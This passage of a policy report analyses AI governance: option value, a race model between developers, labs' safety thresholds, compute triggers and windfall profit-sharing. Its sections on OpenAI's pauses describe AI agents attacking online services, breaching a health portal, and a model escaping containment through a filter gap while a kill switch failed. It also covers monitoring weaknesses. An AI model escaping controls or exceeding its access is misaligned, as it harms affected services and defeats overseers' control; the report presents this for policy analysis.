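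In the earlier example, building capacity is valuable because it raises q, the chance of acting in time. If the chance of danger is 40% and preparation raises q from 40% to 70%, the expected cost of waiting falls from 28.8 to 20.4. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 8.4 for that preparation.

### What it would cost

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would barely burden companies and that the cost would be "measurable in taxpayer dollars". LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's announcement of the essay, more cautiously claims that security and innovation sometimes conflict, but that some policies improve security with little harm to innovation. This is plausible for reporting and government testing, but less clear for compulsory audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are more burdensome, and for whistleblower rules, which could make trade secrets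 easier to take.

They would spend almost without limit. They argue that even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That requires a benefit 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a programme of $1 billion. Preventing a global catastrophe might well be worth that much, but making an agency's reports somewhat better would not. The same reasoning would justify nearly every programme, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The rule from the start of the report that treats any chance of ruin as infinitely bad has much the same problem.

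Money may not be the main constraint either. Winter and Bullock themselves blame slow hiring procedures and a lack of urgency, which a larger budget would not fix.

### Objections from both sides

Libertarian critics fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that powers over reporting, testing and hiring do not lend themselves to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. As a warning, they cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use measures intended for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over its position in contract talks.

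The value of expertise also depends on who directs it. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the case, pointed out that on 29 June the Supreme Court had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the main American regulator of technology companies. The president can now fire its commissioners at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff. It also gives whoever is president control over when the agency uses its powers.

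People who want strict rules now have the opposite complaint, that capacity alone is too little, because a well-informed agency may still fail to stop a dangerous release. Bullock accepts that view as reasonable but argues that his plan would still improve on the present. He and Winter add that a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. Even if they are right about the politics, capacity might not be enough. Legislators could also treat a new institute as proof that they have dealt with the problem, which would make later rules less likely.

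The two replies are hard to reconcile. The measures are hard to abuse because they give agencies little power over companies, but for the same reason no agency could use them to stop a release. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect when a set condition occurs, but they do not draft one. If the agency has to go back to Congress in an emergency, preparation will have raised q much less than the budget suggests.

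They also don't specify when a government should act, except when regulation clearly becomes necessary. Another of Bullock's readers called this the harder problem. Sydney's plan for its desalination plant set a dam level at which construction would start, but the government signed the contract while the dams were well above that level. A plan with no trigger leaves officials even freer to act too early, and just as free to act too late. Some AI companies have tried to define in advance when to act, using safety thresholds, which the next section covers.

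### When developers race

A single planner can wait, but a developer with a rival may not be able to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in December 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. In the model, V is the value of the prize, S is the loser's share of it, π is the chance that the system is safe, I is the cost of deploying, and D is the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

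first mover's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Each rival prefers to go first once the prize exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. The table assumes a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and no payoff for the loser.

| Smallest prize at which | Catastrophe costs each 100 | Catastrophe costs each 1,000 |
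|---|---|---|
| Each rival would rather go first | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploying pays for the first mover | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Deploying pays for both rivals together | 62.5 | 512.5 |

With a prize of 30 and a loss of 100 from catastrophe, the first mover expects to lose 6. It deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 by moving second. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the suicide region, which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

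Developers race faster when they are confident that their own systems are safer than their rivals'. If a developer thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, it would deploy even for no prize, to keep the rival from going first.

The cancellation occurs because the second mover's payoff assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth zero and the harm from a catastrophe would count in full. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND reached a more hopeful result in 2025 for rivals who choose whether to race at all. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from being first. Tan's model describes rivals who already expect each other to go ahead, but it does not prove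 that they must go ahead.

The winner also has to take almost all of the prize. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since Tewari cites data showing that the leading AI companies are converging in quality. If the loser kept 40% of the prize, the first number in the table would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deploying becomes worthwhile for the two rivals combined. Tan therefore recommends that developers agree to share the winnings, and that each put down a deposit it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

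Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the catastrophe cost, or 200 here, and admits that no company could post that much if the catastrophe were global. But Tan's formula counts the deposit as lost only if the system proves unsafe, while Tan writes that the developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. Under the written rule, the loss is certain, and a deposit of 40 has the same effect. That would still be a very large sum for a global catastrophe.

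Tan also expects little from a "warning shot", a smaller but frightening disaster. It would raise the developers' estimate of D, which does not affect when they deploy. It would help only if governments responded by changing the payoffs, for instance by imposing deposits. The need for officials who can write such a rule quickly is a better argument for radical optionality than most of those its proponents give.

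In an AI race, a developer that holds back alone gives up the prize and still bears the risk. If a government binds all the developers in its territory, none of them loses its place to the others by waiting, so a common rule can restore the option to wait. The rule cannot bind foreign developers, and Winter and Bullock use this as an argument against strict rules at home. Tan suggests that countries verify each other's progress. This would calm the race while both sides were far from the finish, but it could set off a sprint near the end unless they had also agreed to share the prize.

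Competition also weakens the case for learning about AI systems by releasing them, because it may make a release hard to reverse. In Gans's model, a planner who withdraws a harmful system loses only its benefits. A company in a race would lose its lead, and a government might be reluctant to order a withdrawal that helped a foreign rival.

### When nobody can act later

Tewari cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argued in 2004 that a sequence of decisions is not automatically a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act, a limit on what it can lose, and a genuine decision to make later.

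The clearest failure in AI law is a ban on acting. In June 2025 Congress considered a budget bill, one version of which would have stopped American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This would have removed the states' right to act without creating any federal rules, and Congress would have found it difficult to reverse, though supporters could describe it as waiting to see how the technology develops. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock recommend that Congress decide on a federal approach to a problem before overriding state laws on it.

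A right to act can also take too long to use. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and an agency needs another year to apply it, but signs of a harm appear only six months beforehand, waiting for those signs means never preventing the harm. The same is true if a developer publishes a model's weights before anyone has tested it, or if the government has no reports or tests from which to learn. These cases belong in the last column of this section's first table, where waiting saves nothing once the harm arrives. If society could not recover from the harm, the loss has no limit, so Adner and Levinthal's second condition fails however quickly the government can move.

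A legislature that isn't ready to write detailed AI rules could still give an agency the power to act. For example, the agency could be allowed to cap the number of users of a new system or halt its release for 90 days. It would have to publish its evidence, courts could review its decisions, and the law would expire after three years unless renewed. Libertarian critics would still worry about abuse, and a 90-day halt would do nothing about a model developed abroad. But officials would no longer need a new law during an emergency, which is the step most likely to delay them.

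## Safety thresholds that trigger action on AI

An agency with the power to halt an AI release also needs to know when to use it. Several AI companies have tried to answer that question for their own models with if-then commitments, in which a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises to add safeguards or stop work if a model has it. One capability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons.

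People who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive can still agree on what its developer should do when it does, as they can with the tipping points in a flood plan. But the developer has to recognise the dangerous capability in time to prepare, and has to keep its promise to act even when that is expensive.

### What triggers action and who decides

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

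| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons, AI placed where it could commit sabotage, automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research, with an earlier alert below each |
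| Who decides | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What happens next | Stronger safeguards, and a public risk report every three to six months | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Response plan at the alert, safety case before release at the level itself |

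All three companies make the decision themselves. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice, though a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's executives need further approval only when they justify a risk largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose. That approval must come from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

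The companies differ most on when they would stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

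Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models able to automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since in the race model of the previous section a developer gains nothing by holding back if its rival goes ahead anyway. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but a government or competitor can't base plans on that. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

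### Anthropic's first activation

Anthropic first activated a stronger level of safeguards, called ASL-3, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but the company could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations and block help with weapons, and tighter protection of the model's weights.

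Anthropic's case is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. The company acted on its doubts without waiting for proof, and had the safeguards ready on the day of release. It had published its plans for them in October 2024, which gave it at least seven months to build them.

Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The rules already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the May revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but the timing made it look as though the company had adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

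### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer. The new risk reports also cover a model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, whereas the old rules focused on capability tests.

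Other changes removed early warnings. The 2023 policy required tests to show that a model was far enough below a threshold to remain safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish this safety margin. In 2024, the company also admitted that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It then dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict it with confidence.

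The margin matters because safeguards take time to build. If a capability grows at a steady rate, the flood planners' calculation becomes:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose safeguards take seven months, as Anthropic's did. If the capability doubles every year, work should start when models reach 67% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, work should start at 30%. A company needs to estimate this margin below the dangerous level to know when to start.

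Anthropic moved the other way on automated research. Its 2025 policy set a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

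The pace test also has a gap, because a laboratory could come to depend heavily on its own models before reaching the trigger. Anthropic requires the pace to be double both what it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. If that earlier pace was a ninefold improvement a year, and progress without AI's help would now have slowed to threefold, then AI that restores it to ninefold has doubled the pace, since two years at threefold also make ninefold. But the pace is no faster than the earlier one, so the model doesn't cross the threshold on this test. Anthropic chose this deliberately in July because it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress.

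Anthropic had practical reasons for most of these revisions, and a fixed test from 2023 would be nearly useless today. However, the executives who would have to obey a threshold also propose its replacement. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the changelog makes them easy to follow, but nobody outside the company can block them.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and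 training.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. This is a serious criticism of the whole approach because, if limited capability keeps the risk low, the argument will stop holding as models improve, and the company needs a reliable way to notice when that happens.

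The review shows the value of giving outsiders access, since readers of the public report could not have learned that the monitoring was weaker. Under the current policy, Anthropic must obtain such a review only if a report contains significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or if the trust asks for one. The raised threshold therefore also delays mandatory review.

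### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework.

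A model reaches OpenAI's cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's agents. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company's framework required the slowdown. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted before it was certain that its model had reached the threshold.

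OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy demand for Astra had forced the company to stop new sign-ups for its most expensive subscription. The threshold therefore delayed the release by five weeks at most. That may have been long enough for the extra testing OpenAI had promised with government agencies and safety organisations, but the company's own leaders decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

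OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

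On 20 September a model in training escaped again. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the filter for internet address lookups and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences by attacking them. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) interprets the escape as a sign that the August improvements had been insufficient.

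OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as the end of the pause, although OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so any remaining delay comes mostly from detecting a problem and deciding to give the order.

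Both general pauses came after an accident had shown that an assumption was wrong, and neither was triggered by a capability threshold. OpenAI's safety case for the September run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. A broken assumption is a much clearer trigger than a capability, because whether the model reached the internet is a yes-or-no question, but it gives no warning before the first failure.

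OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence of safety in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a developer would no longer need to prove danger before acting, but someone independent would still need to judge whether the documentation is good enough.

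### Thresholds based on computing power

Governments have mostly chosen a trigger that is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take 29 days to reach that number. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

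Developers plan how much computing power they will use before they start training, so regulators can get months of warning, which no capability test provides. But training compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, and developers have become better at improving models after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys such improvements, including better prompting and access to tools. Most raised performance on relevant tasks by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

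A fivefold gain matters for models just below a threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's base model, a Chinese system that California's vetoed bill would not have covered, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train. With a fivefold gain, it would perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations but would still fall below the European threshold. Developers now also use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, which counts towards the total, and for letting models reason at length before answering, which does not.

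The Commission can respond by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and number of users. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, so the threshold is a starting point for a decision.

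California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The state's technology department can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it. The law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a company's promises become duties backed by fines. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI now keeps a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties and depends on the compute thresholds, and a separate Preparedness Framework, which does not.

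Legislators can also change their own triggers. The AI Act originally applied its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026. Technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The start moved to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies had to lobby publicly for the delay over many months, while Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own policies whenever their boards agree.

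### Planning a joint response

Company policies cover what one developer will do before something goes wrong. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (March 2026), by Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam, criticises them for assuming that prevention will succeed. They contain no agreed plan for what laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should do together when it fails. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Current policies have no trigger for this, and nobody knows how the other organisations would react.

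The summer's incidents support this criticism. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health insurance portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. A prior agreement about whom to notify, and how soon, might have prevented that delay, whereas a rule for stopping the model would not have.

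Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and each organisation would file a standard-form plan for them, stating what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test them in exercises, much as analysts in robust decision making test a plan against many possible futures. Organisations that filed good plans could get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. Those that failed to act on their own triggers would forfeit a bond.

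Experiments on climate cooperation offer one argument for the registry. Groups whose members all want to avoid a catastrophe often stop contributing when they don't know where the danger point lies. With a registry, each AI company could see what the others would do, which might make holding back seem less futile, even though the companies still wouldn't know where the danger point is.

Safety thresholds face considerable obstacles. Developers benefit from vague plans, which leave them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Detailed plans could reveal weaknesses to attackers, so the authority would have to restrict access. Triggers lose credibility if they produce false alarms and let harm build up if they are too lax. Companies could file plans they don't intend to carry out, and officials could mistake a full registry for readiness. Companies might also get the list of scenarios narrowed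 to suit themselves.

Mengesha answers that a registry could start small, in one country or between two allies, with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. This seems right for sharing information but weaker for the bonds, because volunteers are unlikely to put down money they could lose. A joint pause faces the same difficulty. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI also says it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Until such standards exist, a company that reaches its own threshold has to guess what its competitors will do.

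### Four tests of a trigger

A useful trigger is measurable, leaves time to respond, obliges somebody to act, and cannot be quietly reset once a model reaches it.

| Trigger | Measurable | Lead time | Who must act | Resistance to resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Partly, and less as models improve | Seven months in 2025, no fixed margin now | Company executives | Low, but changes are public |
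| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Partly | Five weeks at most for Astra's release | Company leaders | Low |
| Google DeepMind's alerts | Partly | Some, by design | Internal governance bodies | Low |
| OpenAI's escape alarms | Yes | None before the first failure | Staff, within 30 minutes of an alert | Low |
| EU computing threshold | Yes, but a poor guide to danger | Often months | Developer, by law | Fairly high |
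| Proposed registry | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario | Organisation that filed the plan | Fairly high if it posted a bond |

Company thresholds track the danger more closely than legal ones but are less binding. A law could combine the two, using computing power to decide which developers must submit to testing and independent test results to decide when they must act. Measurement would remain a problem, and METR's review suggests that problem is getting worse.

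Most of these triggers are hedges. Suppose safeguards cost 10 a year in a five-year plan, and a dangerous model is forecast to arrive at the start of the third year. A developer that waits for the trigger pays 30 if the forecast is right, 50 if the model arrives at the start of the first year, and 10 if it arrives at the start of the fifth. The two surprises average 30, the same as the forecast, so surprise brings no gain even if the safeguards are always ready in time. Any harm done while the developer catches up makes an early arrival worse, and so makes the average outcome worse than the forecast one. The developer still saves 20 compared with installing everything on the first day, which is a good reason to use a trigger, but the saving comes from waiting rather than from surprise.

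One clause in Anthropic's policy comes closer to gaining from surprise. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. This tightens the standard when safety turns out to be cheaper than expected, just as the Montreal Protocol's members tightened its limits when substitutes for CFCs proved cheaper than expected. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a release until it has caught up, and no other company has to follow. One laboratory's discovery would raise the standard for every large developer if a regulator could make the better safeguard compulsory.

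## AI measures that could gain from surprise

Safety thresholds mostly limit losses, but some other AI measures are more likely to leave society better off when a forecast is wrong. A public claim on AI profits pays most if AI earns far more than expected. Laws drafted before a crisis, and safety methods that improve after each failure, help only if something goes wrong and the damage is small enough for society to absorb. Companies and governments have tried small versions of all these measures.

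### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that no firm could earn them without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely.

The preliminary formula works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output (the value of everything the world produces in a year). A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

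Suppose world output is $120 trillion, so the brackets start at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company earning $2 trillion a year would owe 1% of $1,080 billion and 20% of $800 billion, or $170.8 billion. The table compares this with a simple 5% share of profits, in billions of dollars.

| | Low profit, 400 | Forecast, 1,200 | High profit, 2,000 | Average of the two surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
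| Windfall Clause | 2.8 | 10.8 | 170.8 | 86.8 |
| Flat 5% share | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The clause pays 76 more on average when the forecast fails than when it holds, while the flat share pays the same on average either way. The clause's rate rises with profit, so its payoff is convex for the recipient.

Society as a whole gains less, since the payment is a transfer from shareholders. It adds value only if a dollar is worth more to the people who receive it than to those who give it up. If it is worth w times as much:

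gain to society = (w − 1) × payment

The 76 is a real gain if w is 2 but disappears if w is 1. A country without a leading AI company is better off, because nearly all of its share would come from abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues count these payments across borders as a main advantage over taxes, which mostly stay in the country that collects them. The clause would pay little or nothing if AI disappointed investors or caused a disaster that wiped out its makers' profits. For people whose wages fall because AI does their work, the clause is a hedge, since they would probably rather have kept their jobs.

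Signing a windfall clause early has a low expected cost because most companies will never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would then owe $488 billion annually. They put the expected cost today at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At the 10% annual discount rate they state, the cost is closer to $1 billion. A large company could still afford that, and American courts judge corporate gifts by what directors could expect when they made them.

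### Would a company keep the promise?

No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025, before the arrangement had paid the nonprofit anything. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead received shares worth about $130 billion and a right to more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the stake at 26% and reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half.

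The right to extra shares is a warrant, which pays only if OpenAI does extremely well. It is probably the closest thing in force to a Windfall Clause. But the Foundation decides how to spend the money, so the public has no direct claim on it. The change also shows that a company can renegotiate its promise as the payout becomes more likely. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain over the terms because OpenAI started as a charity, and they would have much less power over an ordinary company.

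Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry in a 2020 critique, which Cullen O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022). Leike argued that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause, while its drafters might have had $10 million to write it. He doubts that one side in a court case has ever outspent the other by much more than 1,000 to 1, let alone a million to 1. The $10 trillion is too high. Under the published brackets and the world output that O'Keefe and colleagues assume for 2060, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still an enormous incentive to look for loopholes.

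Extra legal spending has diminishing returns, as one reader replied, and a well-drafted contract could improve the odds. O'Keefe suggests naming one or a few recipients with a strong interest in suing, making the company pay their legal costs, and turning the right to payment into a security that investors can hold.

A company's promise to share windfall profits may be hard to enforce in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student about English courts, warns that judges might dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" and award very little. A company that owed $170.8 billion and saw a 20% chance of having to pay in full would expect to lose about $34 billion by breaking its promise, plus legal fees. It could also sell its technology to a good-faith buyer who had not signed the clause, and a court would not undo the sale. The student recommends promising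 a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

Shares also help if a company relocates, because moving abroad might free it from a national profits tax but would not cancel its existing shares. It could still shift its best assets into a new company, so the contract would have to cover that too. Officials can sometimes get a promise to stay. Fortune (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got one from OpenAI as part of the 2025 deal.

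### Public shareholdings and taxes

Several proposals in 2026 would give the public shares directly. In April OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomed the idea as a way to broaden ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes all its ideas as early and exploratory. In July NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reported that leading AI companies might each put 5% of their shares into a government fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

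Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies (Thomson Reuters, *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*). His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% yearly dividend would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions.

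Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that a fund cannot keep its influence and also spend its wealth, because technology companies pay tiny dividends and the government would have to sell shares to raise money. This is right, but the fund would lose its influence gradually. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would still have half of them after 13 years. Cameron's stronger point is that the companies would not be worth $7 trillion in total to the fund once the government had taken half of each with the stated aim of slowing them down.

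Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a different trigger, the unemployment rate. It recommends retraining grants and wage insurance at around 5% unemployment and larger unemployment benefits at 10%. It reserves new taxes, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment. This is a hedge, because the money arrives when workers are worse off. An unemployment trigger could miss a windfall that left people in work at lower pay, so Anthropic wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well.

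None of these plans had become law by autumn 2026. Cameron cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected the 5% idea, and President Trump said in October only that he might do something similar. The government has bought shares in other companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The value of such a stake rises and falls with the share price.

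A flat stake has the same payoff as the 5% share in the table. If the government gets it free, it cannot lose money, but surprise does not raise the stake's average payoff. To gain from surprise, the public would need a share that grows with the company's success. A fund could take 1% of a company now, plus warrants for another 10% that are worth something only if the company's value rises tenfold.

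### Owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when its own regulators delay a product. If a safety review cut OpenAI's valuation by 10% from the $852 billion investors gave it in March, a 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion and a 50% stake $42.6 billion. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The conflict already had a practical example when news of the talks about the stake broke, because the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT 5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

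Companies may like the conflict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI could be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply to critics of government stakes in general that public ownership has civic as well as financial benefits. That is a reasonable argument for voting shares, but voting shares also give politicians the most control over a company.

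The conflict of interest would be smaller if an independent manager held non-voting shares and the safety regulator had no part in the fund. Norway's oil fund goes further and invests only outside Norway. An AI fund could similarly hold shares in companies from many countries, though it would then depend less on the profits of any one developer.

A Windfall Clause or a large public warrant has a payoff that could gain from surprise, but it remains unproven until a court or government has collected a large sum from an unwilling company. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is the first real test.

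### Why shocks can help prepared laws

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a law tends to pass when people notice a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood favours action. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the proposals that pass have usually been written beforehand.

For example, a bill to tighten American drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children. The next June, Congress passed the law, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

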